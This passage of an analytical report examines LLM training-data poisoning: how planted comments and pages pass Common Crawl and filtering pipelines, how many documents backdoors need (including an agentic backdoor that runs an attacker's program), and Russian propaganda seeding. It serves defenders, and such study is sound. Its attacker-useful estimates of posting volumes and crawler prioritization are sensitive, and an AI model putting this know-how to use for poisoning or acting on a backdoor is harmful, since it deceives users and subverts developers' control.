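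Even experienced investigators disagree about what chatbots' answers show. NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's narratives in 33 percent of their answers, while the academic study found support for disinformation in 5 percent and attributed it to gaps in reliable coverage. The two used different prompts and ways of judging an answer. Repeated claims are also hard to trace to the Pravda network because it copies everything it publishes. A model could have learned the same claim from RT, a Telegram channel or any other site that carried it.

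### Months of waiting and no sales to count

The operator of the hacked-site network GR could see new pages rise in Google's results within a day. A seeder has to wait for a developer to train and release a new model. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, seven months after its training data ended. Olmo 3 appeared in November 2025, about eleven months after the newest crawl in its corpus. A page that missed either cutoff had to wait for a later model.

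When that model arrives, a seeder can't isolate the effect of the seeded text by comparing the model with the one before, because the developer will also have changed the rest of the training data and probably the filters, the model's size and the post-training. A spammer who rewrites a title also gets a noisy signal but can repeat the trial the next week, while a seeder may get only one or two trials a year.

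Seeders can quickly check how their pages fare in the early steps. They can look up their pages in each new Common Crawl index. Burns notes that Common Crawl also publishes the link-based scores that help its crawler decide which sites to visit, and a free tool shows them for about 18 million domains. Some developers release the classifiers that score pages for quality, so anyone can test a page with them the same day. A defender who publishes a filter should assume that seeders have studied it. With more money, a seeder can also train a small model on the planted text, as researchers do.

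All of these are substitutes for the result the seeder wants, and they can mislead. Sentient Futures, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for nonhuman beings, offers a tool for generating texts for training data and scores the texts automatically. Contreras Malagón, who responded to the group's prize contest in 2026, tried texts on three AI systems and found that those with the highest scores changed the systems' behavior least. This was one person's test on finished systems, so it is weak evidence of what the texts would do in training. Still, a seeder who relies on such a score could spend months producing the wrong kind of text. Spammers are less likely to make that mistake because they can count their sales.

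Poor feedback would ruin a spammer, who has to recover the cost of the campaign from buyers. Most seeders don't need their campaigns to make money. Silverbook wrote in his funding request that he would probably do the project anyway and pay for it himself, and $5,000 covered part of the cost of generating about a billion tokens. Fernway's maker has to sell slug bait, but it can treat a few web pages as advertising and never find out whether they worked.

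A propaganda contractor may only need to satisfy its client. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* cites earlier research suggesting that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. Millions of articles in dozens of languages would look impressive in a report to a client, whether or not any model had learned from them. A defender therefore can't conclude that the Pravda network works just because it has kept going despite sanctions and very few direct readers.

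## Estimating whether a planted page gets into the corpus

Planted text reaches a training corpus only if the seeder gets it onto a web page, a crawler fetches the page, the software that extracts plain text from it keeps the planted part, and the page passes the developer's filters. The inclusion probability is the chance that one attempt passes every step. It is the product of the chances at each step, so the campaign fails if the chance at any step is close to zero.

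Graf and colleagues estimate this product with a method they call HALFLIFE. They applied it to comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own:

inclusion probability = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Each probability after the first counts only the pages that got through the earlier steps.

### Comments on other people's pages

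Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for traces of comment software and found them on 3.4 percent. They replaced the genuine comments in the saved copies with planted ones, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the copies through the text extractor and filters behind Olmo 3's corpus. They posted nothing on real websites. The extractor, meant to remove menus and other clutter, also removed some comments. The table shows what would happen if a seeder tried a million crawled pages.

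| Step | Share that gets through | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through about 5.5 percent of pages (28.8% × 40.4% × 47.1%), and the whole chain lets through 0.13 percent. (The 0.15 percent in the paper's introduction doesn't match the product of its reported rates.) To get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, a seeder would have to try about 250 / 0.00134 pages, or roughly 190,000. That many attempts would yield 250 documents on average, so a seeder who stopped there would fall short about half the time.

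The 190,000 are crawled pages of every kind, and only about 6,300 of them have a comment section. A seeder would ignore the rest, so treating 190,000 as the number of comments a seeder must post overestimates the work about thirtyfold.

However, a page with comments may not accept new ones from strangers. Graf and colleagues also found 372,883 pages with comment software, of which 84,429 had a form that anyone could use without an account. These pages evidently come from a different sample, since they outnumber the pages scanned for the main estimate. If the same share, about 23 percent, were open in the main sample, the inclusion probability would fall to 0.03 percent of all crawled pages. But the seeder would still need only about 6,300 open pages, and a crawl the size of August 2026's would contain about 16 million of them.

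So the number of comment sections hardly limits a seeder. Spam filters and moderators might, but a saved page doesn't show which comments they would have blocked or deleted. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that their figure may be too high for this reason.

The filters mostly respond to the page around the comment. With their original comments, 7.2 percent of the pages passed, compared with 5.5 percent with planted ones, and the researchers found no significant effect from the swap. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but survival did not significantly improve. The English filter's 40.4 percent pass rate is close to the English share of Common Crawl, which Burns puts at roughly 41 percent. That filter mainly sorts pages by language, whether or not they contain planted comments.

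HALFLIFE also leaves out the chance that the crawler returns to a page. Its sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, but a comment posted today gets into the archive only if the crawler fetches that page again. Common Crawl (2026) explained in July that its crawler estimates how quickly each page changes and returns less and less often to those that rarely do, so an old blog post could wait a long time for its next visit. Infrequent visits lower the chance that any one crawl includes the comment by an unknown amount, though a comment that stays up can be captured later.

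Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13 percent with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in Olmo 3's web-scale corpus. The comparison shows how large the opportunity is, but no plausible campaign would reach 0.13 percent, because a seeder would have to comment on every suitable page in the crawl, about 73 million of 2.14 billion.

### Text that visitors see and crawlers miss

Anyone can buy advertising space on thousands of websites through automated exchanges without each owner's approval. Graf and colleagues also tested this route into the corpus, and it failed at the capture step. Of the 1,056,481 advertising slots they found on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl, 92.9 percent were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

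Common Crawl saves the file a web server sends and doesn't run the scripts in it. An advertisement arrives only after a script in the visitor's browser has started an auction for the space, so the saved page doesn't include the ad the visitor saw.

Even a crawler that runs scripts gives an advertiser little chance of getting text into the corpus. The researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser and let the advertisements load. Of 40,746 ad slots, 75.9 percent held a separate document from another address, which browsers keep apart from the page's own text. Another 5.6 percent put text on the page, but none of it came from advertisers. Two thirds of that text was topic suggestions that Google generates when no ad fills the slot, and the rest was stray code.

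These results cover only advertisements that outside networks place automatically. Sponsored articles are ordinary text on the page, but each website's owner has to agree to publish them, which would be hard to arrange on thousands of sites.

The Chinese network Glassbridge lost its articles in the same way. Its pages load their text by script, so DFRLab found empty shells in the archive. But Common Crawl captured the sites' paid press releases intact, because these are part of the file that the server sends. A defender who checks whether a site appears in the archive therefore has to open the captured pages, because a count of captures would include both the empty articles and the intact press releases.

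### The same text in different pipelines

HALFLIFE's 5.5 percent comes from one developer's filters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran the same texts through several public pipelines and got very different results. They were studying tools that opponents of AI training use against crawlers. One, Poison Fountain, returns fluent text and code with deliberate errors. Others, called tarpits, generate endless mazes of pages to waste a crawler's time. The researchers collected or generated about 2,000 samples from each tool and tested them alongside ordinary pages.

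| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Text from the tarpit Nepenthes | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The percentages show how much of each text survived the filtering pipelines of three public training corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. Poison Fountain's faulty text was about 500 times as likely to survive C4's pipeline as DCLM's. The strictest pipeline removed genuine documentation almost as thoroughly as the faulty text, so it was not detecting errors. FineWeb's pipeline removed a larger share of the genuine documentation than of the faulty text. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the losses in Poison Fountain's text to a single formatting rule.

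Code passed more easily. The pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0 percent of unfiltered code from GitHub. Three of the researchers checked a sample of the poisoned code by hand and found defects in two thirds of it.

A defender therefore can't apply HALFLIFE's estimate to another developer's model, where it could be too high or too low by a large factor. Someone with access to the pipeline can get a much better estimate by running known planted text through it, as both teams did.

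Zhang and colleagues also looked for this kind of text in real archives. They identified eight public sites that Reddit users had described as serving it. In its six crawls from January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 704 captures of tool output from three of these sites, containing 564 distinct documents. It stored none from the other five. One of these blocked AI crawlers, and another loaded its text by script, as Glassbridge does.

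One tarpit page, captured in early 2025, made it into the released FineWeb corpus. This confirms that deliberately generated junk can pass through a real crawl and pipeline, which HALFLIFE only simulated. But one page is far too few to estimate a rate from. It also came from a tool designed to waste crawlers' time, and nothing suggests that the page changed any model.

The number of documents per site varied widely. The Nepenthes maze supplied 495 and Poison Fountain's own feed only 14, although both can produce new text indefinitely. An independent site running Poison Fountain didn't appear in Common Crawl. Two sites belonging to the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit, supplied 4,353 documents, though they weren't among the eight because no Reddit post had mentioned them. Producing more text evidently doesn't guarantee more captures, because the crawler also has to visit the site and keep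 fetching pages from it.

### How Common Crawl chooses what to fetch

Fernway's maker has its own website, so it doesn't need to post the slug-bait article in anyone else's comment section. It can be sure of getting the article online, but the crawler may not fetch it.

Common Crawl knows of far more pages than it collects. Baack (2024) interviewed its staff for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* and reports that its internal database held 25 billion addresses in August 2023, when each crawl collected about three billion pages. Many domains are left out of a crawl entirely. Common Crawl mapped the links in its crawls from June to August 2026 and counted 119.7 million domains. The August crawl collected pages from 33.1 million, according to Common Crawl's announcement of that crawl, so more than 70 percent of the known domains had no pages in it.

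To choose among them, Common Crawl relies on harmonic centrality, which measures how close a domain lies to all the others in the link graph, the map of which domains link to which. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, recommend it partly because it copes with sites that have no path of links between them. *In-Core Computation of Geometric Centralities with HyperBall* (2013) gives the formula for a site x:

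H(x) = sum over all other sites y of 1 / d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from y to x. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to x adds nothing.

Suppose the web consists of a garden magazine, a newspaper, a hobby blog and Fernway. The newspaper, the blog and Fernway all link to the magazine. The magazine links to the newspaper, and the blog also links to Fernway.

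| Site | Distance from the other sites | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Magazine | newspaper 1, blog 1, Fernway 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Newspaper | magazine 1, blog 2, Fernway 2 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 |
| Fernway | blog 1, no path from the others | 1 |
| Blog | no path from any site | 0 |

Fernway's link to the magazine raises the magazine's score but not Fernway's. If the magazine linked back, Fernway would be one link from the magazine and two from the newspaper, and its score would rise from 1 to 2.5.

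Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) correctly describes the score as a measure of how reachable a site is from all the others. A January 2026 post by Common Crawl reverses the direction of the links, describing a domain with a high score as one that can reach many others in a few steps. That measure would be a poor guide for a crawler, since any site owner could raise the score by adding outgoing links.

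Spammers often build link farms, groups of sites that exist only to link to one another or to a site the spammer wants to promote. By itself, a farm of 1,000 domains can add at most 1,000 to a site's harmonic centrality. A site that 50 million domains can reach in four steps gets 12.5 million from those domains alone. This fits Common Crawl's claim that harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate than PageRank, which interconnected spam pages can inflate.

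A domain's score affects both its chance of a visit and the number of pages the crawler may take. Sebastian Nagel, who worked on the crawl, wrote in reply to Patel (2020), in *page level webgraph? and opening BVgraph files*, that the domain's rank also limits how many of its subdomains the crawler may visit. Splitting one website into hundreds of subdomains therefore wouldn't give the owner an unlimited page allowance.

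According to Baack, Common Crawl gives extra priority to new addresses and to those it hasn't visited for some time. It has no fixed minimum score, and the cutoff depends on how many pages it wants that month. Its director told Baack that a crawl ten times the size would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk. Staff also watch for interconnected spam pages that could trap the crawler, and intervene by hand when necessary.

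A corpus seeder thus also faces a ranking, but one that is much easier to pass than a search spammer's. Google's first page has ten places per query, while a Common Crawl release has room for about two billion pages. The crawl's ranking also doesn't depend on how well a page answers a question. A page that barely makes the cutoff gets the same place in the archive as one from the best-connected site on the web. At this step, inclusion in training data is closer to an entrance requirement with a limit on pages per domain, although Burns writes that it "behaves like a ranking factor".

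Common Crawl goes further in its January post, arguing that better-connected sites gain weight in training because its crawler captures them more often. Repeated captures of an unchanged page add little if the developer removes copies, as the Olmo 3 team did. A larger page allowance matters more, because it lets in pages with different text. But how well connected a site is only loosely predicts how many of its pages are captured. Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its page counts, because it obeys their robots.txt files and tries not to overload their servers.

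A page that misses one crawl can still make a later one. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, model this as repeated draws from a changing collection. Let α be the chance that a page stays online from one crawl to the next, and c the chance that a crawl fetches a page that is still there. In each round, the page disappears with probability 1 − α, gets fetched with probability αc, or survives without a visit and waits for the next round. The chance that a visit comes before the page disappears is therefore

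αc / (1 − α + αc)

With invented values of α = 0.95 and c = 0.1, this is 0.095 / 0.145, or about 66 percent, so a page with a one-in-ten chance per crawl would probably get into the archive eventually.

This simple version treats all pages alike, and Paris and colleagues found that it didn't fit Common Crawl's records. They got a better fit by assuming a permanent core of pages that every crawl captures and other pages that come and go. The pages outside the core still didn't all seem to have the same chance of being captured. For Fernway's small website, c could be well below the average.

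This may not apply to the largest AI companies. Baack names Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among those with their own crawlers, and their rules for choosing pages may be quite different.

### The Pravda network in the archive

The English-language Pravda site had 37 pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab, which published these counts in April 2026, thinks the domain had probably become more valuable to the crawler. It also credits the site's robots.txt file and sitemap for the increase.

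The sitemap may have mattered only once the domain counted as important. According to an undated reply in the Common Crawl mailing-list thread *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, the crawler follows some of the links in sitemaps, and only for important domains. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that hundreds of outside websites linked to Pravda articles, and the domain may have become important through those links. This is a guess, because DFRLab doesn't give the domain's harmonic centrality.

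The number of pages on the site grew much faster than the number in the archive, which is what a limit on pages per domain would produce. If the site had reached such a limit, publishing twice as many articles would have done little to increase the number captured.

DFRLab concludes that so much propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The count of captured pages doesn't justify that much confidence, because developers filter pages after capture. Zhang and colleagues' unfiltered sample was 28.1 percent English. If the 40,000 pages passed at the same rate as the average English page in that sample, about 22,000 would survive C4's pipeline, 12,000 FineWeb's and 300 DCLM's. But Pravda pages are not average, since many repeat text from elsewhere and some developers block the network by name, so the real number could be zero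 for one model and thousands for another.

### What a model's recall reveals

DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the openings of known articles. The model completed RT's story about biological laboratories but no articles from Reliable Russian News, even though that site had nearly 10,000 archived pages.

The RT result is strong evidence that the article's text was in the training data, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce a long passage word for word by chance. It doesn't show where the text came from. DFRLab thinks the 17 or more captures in Common Crawl probably explain why the model memorized the article so well. But Meta removes duplicates before training, which may have reduced those captures to one. Other websites could also have republished the article, adding copies to the training data that a search for RT's own page wouldn't find.

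The other texts the model reproduced probably also existed in several places. A commercial service had distributed one of them, a press release for a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary about the Iraq War. The model also recalled phone numbers and web addresses from announcements by Glassbridge's public relations firms, details that publicity firms repeat from release to release. This is consistent with repetition making recall easier, though DFRLab didn't test that directly.

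The failure with Reliable Russian News is much harder to interpret. How far a failed test should change anyone's mind depends on r, the chance that the model would have reproduced the text if it had trained on it. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that a text is as likely to be in the corpus as not, and that the model can't reproduce text it has never seen. After a failed test, Bayes' rule gives

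P(in the corpus | not reproduced) = (1 − r) / (2 − r)

If r is 0.9, the probability falls from 50 percent to 9 percent, so the text was probably absent. If r is 0.05, it falls only to 49 percent, and the investigator has learned almost nothing. Testing more articles from the same site helps less than one might expect, because the model may have failed to memorize all of them for the same reason.

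DFRLab didn't measure r, and it can't infer r from the RT article because it chose that article for being popular and persistent. It also compares 17 captures of one article with 10,000 captures spread across an entire site. If each page on that site appeared only once or twice, the model may have had little chance to memorize any of them.

DFRLab says the failure shows that inclusion in Common Crawl doesn't guarantee inclusion in Meta's training data. That is almost certainly true, given how much the filters remove, but the failed test doesn't establish it. In the section's heading, DFRLab makes the stronger claim that the Russian operation has made little progress in compromising language models. But a recitation test can miss changes in a model's preferences like those Graf and colleagues found by comparing the probabilities of different answers.

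The Olmo 3 models would allow a better test, because their corpus is public. An investigator could pick articles that are in it, group them by how many copies the corpus contains, and measure how often the models reproduce articles from each group. That would give an estimate of r for those models, and a failed test on another article could then be some evidence that the article is not in the corpus.

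## Estimating how many planted documents a goal takes

A defender can use the inclusion probability to estimate how many of a seeder's attempts end up in the corpus. To judge a campaign, the defender also needs n, the number of planted documents needed to change the model. The estimate for comment sections set n to 250, the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, but other goals may take far more.

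Much depends on whether the seeder has to reach a certain count of documents or a certain topic share. If the count decides, n stays the same however large the corpus grows. If topic share decides, n grows with everything that other people have written on the question. To get a share s when the corpus already holds C documents of similar length on the question, a seeder needs

n = s × C / (1 − s)

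In the earlier slug-bait example, with 90,000 competing documents, a seeder needed 10,000 planted documents to supply a tenth of the text on the subject. Supplying half would take 90,000, and nine tenths would take 810,000. If the developer doubles the corpus and slug bait comes up as often as before, all three numbers double, but a seeder who needs a fixed 250 documents doesn't have to write any more.

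An experiment can show whether the count or the topic share decides the outcome only if it changes one while holding the other fixed. Few experiments do this cleanly. Researchers also tend to report the planted text's share of the whole corpus rather than its share of the text on the topic. Three hundred pages about Fernway would be a tiny fraction of a large corpus but could be nearly all the text about Fernway in it.

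### Gibberish from 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, which makes eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the training data and trained three models at each count, for a total of 72.

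The planted documents taught the models to write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results (how unpredictable the text is). They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text was noticeably broken by that point. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, so the threshold for this behavior lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

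The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 percent of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, so the planted share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the effect. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after a similar number of planted documents, even though the larger ones had been trained on far more clean text by then.

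This is good evidence that the number of planted documents determines whether the attack works, at least for a backdoor of this kind. Almost no other documents contain the trigger, so the seeder's share of the topic would be close to 100 percent with either 25 or 250 documents, and only the count could explain a difference in results.

The result held for another behavior, switching from English to German after a trigger. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its training and continued on data in which 0.1 to 5 percent of the samples were planted. Success again depended mainly on how many planted samples the model had seen. It held in post-training too. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to switch languages more than 80 percent of the time, whether the whole set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. (Someone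 who only publishes web pages usually can't reach that data.)

Producing gibberish and switching languages are among the simplest backdoor behaviors, and the researchers leave open whether more complex ones need more documents.

Documents also vary in length. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged about 50, so supplying 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 such comments. If the number of tokens matters more than the number of documents, a seeder would have to post about 213,000 comments on open pages rather than 6,300. Souly and colleagues didn't test documents of different lengths separately, so a defender can't tell which figure is closer to the true number.

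Clean text can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, meaning they gave the finished model further training on a small set of examples. After training on 5,000 planted examples alone, the model never showed the planted behavior, which was answering in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, which cut the planted share from 100 percent to less than 5, the model responded in German to 72 percent of the prompts that contained the trigger and to none of the others.

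They explain this with a simple regression. Let the strength of the behavior be

behavior = a × task + b × trigger

where task and trigger are 1 if present and 0 if absent. Every planted example contains the task, the trigger and the behavior, so any values with a + b = 1 fit the data, and the model tends to credit the task. The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behavior. They force a toward 0 and b toward 1, so the trigger alone now produces the behavior.

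A minimum number of planted examples was still needed. In a test of a different behavior on a smaller model, 600 planted examples mixed with 20,000 clean ones produced the behavior in 77 percent of answers, while 100 planted examples in a set of the same size produced it in 8 percent.

These percentages come from small fine-tuning sets and don't carry over to pretraining, where nearly all the text is clean. They matter to a developer who tests suspicious documents by training a small model only on them. That model might behave normally even though the same documents would create a backdoor in a model trained on a larger mixture.

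### A backdoor that runs a program

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behavior. The models were agents that carry out a user's requests by typing commands into a computer, and the backdoor made them download and run a program chosen by the attacker. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on public web text containing planted documents, then post-trained each one on clean data in the same three stages as Olmo 3.

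The experiment used two triggers, with about 1,000 prompts for each. The agent answered each prompt 32 times, and the attack counted as a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. This measure favors the attacker, though a real agent would also encounter a trigger many times. With planted text making up 0.1 percent of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents, the attack on the largest model succeeded for 92.7 percent of prompts with one trigger and 10.5 percent with the other. The command appeared in 50.9 and 1.8 percent of individual answers, respectively. Models trained without planted documents never produced it.

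The table shows how results for the less effective trigger changed with the number of documents.

| Planted documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The bottom row averages three runs, all on 100 billion tokens. Every other figure comes from a single run, and the two smaller models were trained on less text in those runs. For the more effective trigger, 250 documents gave 0 percent at all three model sizes, and 2,500 gave 0 percent at the two sizes tested.

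Hu and colleagues emphasize that the backdoor survived with only 2,500 documents. With the trigger, the model produced the command on 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4 percent) and in roughly 22 of 32,000 answers. Without the trigger, it never produced the command on those tasks, so the effect is probably real but very small. They compare the 1.4 percent with 20 percent in a run with 200 times as much planted text. That run was the strongest of three, and the weakest reached 3.8 percent.

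The results vary too much between runs to draw a curve of success against the number of planted documents. The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with 50,000 documents than with 2,500. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8 percent with 50,000 documents, more than in any of its three runs with ten times as many. It is also unclear from the table whether success depends on the number of planted documents or on their share of the corpus. The three runs with 50,000 documents had planted shares of 0.07, 0.025 and 0.01 percent, and neither the constant count nor the falling share predicts their results.

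The zeros at 250 documents are more informative, because they suggest that Souly and colleagues' threshold doesn't extend to this behavior, at least at these model sizes. Part of the gap may come from document length, since Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens. Their 2,500 documents total about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to make a model three times the size produce gibberish.

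Larger models were more vulnerable. With the more effective trigger and 0.1 percent planted text, the success rate was 13.1 percent in the smallest model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest, although all three had read the same number of planted documents and the same amount of clean text. Three small sizes are not enough to tell whether this trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

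Ordinary post-training didn't remove the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the more effective trigger, the success rate was 30.2 percent after pretraining, when the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. It rose to 92.0 percent after the model was trained to imitate sample answers and barely changed in the two later stages.

Souly and colleagues got the opposite result with their German backdoor, which almost disappeared after they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples. But these examples directly countered the backdoor by teaching the model to answer in English even when the user wrote in German. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has no reason to write such examples. Continuing to pretrain on clean text requires no such knowledge, but it weakened the backdoor only slowly.

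### Preferences between companies

Many seeders want to influence ordinary answers, so they can't rely on a trigger. Graf and colleagues tested this with three pairs of competing companies (carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and vaccine makers). For each pair, they wrote short questions and answers that favored one company, planted 40 of them in the training data, and kept 20 others for testing. They then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer favoring the chosen company or to the same answer with the names swapped. A neutral model would favor the chosen company half the time, and the clean models did so 52 to 55 percent of the time.

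They trained five sizes of model, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with planted text making up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the tokens. These figures are shares of the whole corpus, but the number of planted tokens follows from them, because each model read about 40 tokens per parameter:

planted tokens = planted share × 40 × parameters

For the model with 65 million parameters and a share of 0.01 percent, this gives 0.0001 × 40 × 65 million = 260,000 planted tokens. We calculated the token counts in the table, and the shifts are Graf and colleagues' results. Each model is listed next to one trained on a similar number of planted tokens, but at a share ten times larger or smaller.

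| Planted tokens | Model size | Planted share | Shift in base model | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
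| 6 million | 150 million | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |

In the base models, similar token counts produced similar shifts in three of the four comparisons, even though the planted text's share of the training data differed tenfold. In the fourth, the model with the larger share moved almost 5 points further. Share alone predicts the results less well. At a constant 0.001 percent, the shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, as the planted text grew from 26,000 to 520,000 tokens. Beyond a few million tokens, more planted text made little difference, and no shift exceeded 21 points.

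So the number of planted documents seems to matter more than their share of the corpus here too, even though the corpus contains plenty of other text about these companies. The evidence is weaker than it is for gibberish because model size changed along with the amount of clean text. A larger model may learn more from each document, which would offset a lower share. Training one size of model on different amounts of text, as Souly and colleagues did, would remove that uncertainty.

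The 260,000 tokens equal about 5,200 comments of 50 tokens each. But Graf and colleagues used only 40 different texts, so each must have appeared about 130 times. A pipeline that removes recurring passages, as Olmo 3's does, might delete many of those repetitions. Graf and colleagues put the planted text directly into the training data, so their experiment doesn't measure this loss.

Post-training erased most of the preference in the larger models. It only trained the models to imitate sample answers from Olmo 3's public chat and safety data, with no planted text. At the highest planted share, the smallest model kept 40 percent of its shift and the largest kept less than 15 percent. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, planted shares of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 percent left shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points after post-training, so planting a hundred times as much text gained the seeder essentially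 nothing. With only 20 test questions per pair of companies, shifts this small may be noise. Two other formats of planted text left shifts of 2.2 and −0.3 points in the same model.

The preference faded more in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor was strongest in the largest one. This may be because a trigger never appears in clean post-training, so nothing there contradicts the backdoor, while every new answer a model learns can disturb a general preference. Neither team tested this explanation. The two teams also used different model sizes and kinds of post-training.

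These results are discouraging for Fernway's maker. A few thousand planted comments might tilt a base model toward Fernway, but people use the finished chatbot. The test also measures small differences in probability, so even a shift of several points may not change which brand a chatbot names when a dog owner asks for advice.

### Facts that other documents contradict

A seeder who wants a chatbot to give a false answer to a settled question has to compete with many documents that give the right one. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested how many false statements it takes to overturn a fact that a model already knows. The researchers took already trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on short texts about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest. The texts imitated news, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other styles.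 For each fact, some texts gave the correct answer and the rest all gave the same false one.

The researchers then asked the models questions in several formats. They classed an answer as correct if it matched the true answer, poisoned if it matched the planted one, and ambiguous otherwise.

| False share of the texts | Answers that matched the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
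| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

(The paper's abstract says that false shares of 50 to 100 percent flip more than 55 percent of answers. According to its results section, that applies only from 90 percent.)

Between a quarter and a third of answers were ambiguous at nearly every share of planted texts, so the planted answers mostly replaced correct ones instead of making the models unsure. Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones, although one might expect obscure subjects to be easier to corrupt. However, the experiment included as many texts supporting an obscure fact as a famous one, while the web usually has far fewer for obscure facts.

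The design can't fully separate the apparent effect of topic share from an effect of the number of texts. The training data contained only the tested facts, and every run had the same length, so raising the false share from 10 to 90 percent meant nine times as many false texts and a ninth as many true ones.

A rough calculation from the training settings suggests that the true texts protected the model. Each run had 12,000 steps with four texts each, or about 920 texts per fact. In the runs with only false texts, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps, when the model had trained on about 77 false texts per fact. By the end of a run with a 10 percent false share, it had trained on about 92 false texts per fact, yet at least 91 percent of its answers didn't match the planted falsehood. The main difference was that it had also trained on about 830 true texts per fact. The comparison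 is imperfect because a visible shift isn't the same as a majority of false answers, and the size of each training adjustment changed over the run.

The percentages probably overstate the effect the same shares would have in a full corpus, because Churina and colleagues trained almost entirely on the disputed facts, did so after the rest of pretraining, and did no post-training.

Experiments on contradictory training data give stronger evidence that share matters. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that came with both right and wrong solutions. In one set of experiments, every wrong solution followed the same false rule. When right and wrong solutions were equally common, the models gave each close to half of the probability, showing no built-in preference for the truth. When 60 percent of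 solutions followed the false rule, a model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72 percent of comparisons. At 80 percent, it did so in 90 percent.

The even split hardly changed with model and dataset size. An 86-million-parameter model trained on 5,000 problems assigned 48.8 percent of the probability to the right solution, and a 418-million-parameter model trained on 1.4 million problems assigned it 49.7 percent. Adding false solutions therefore didn't increase their share of the probability as long as the number of right ones grew equally.

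Inconsistent errors did less well. To measure this, Krestnikov compared the right answer with every wrong answer that the errors could have produced:

share of right answer = P(right) / (P(right) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers)

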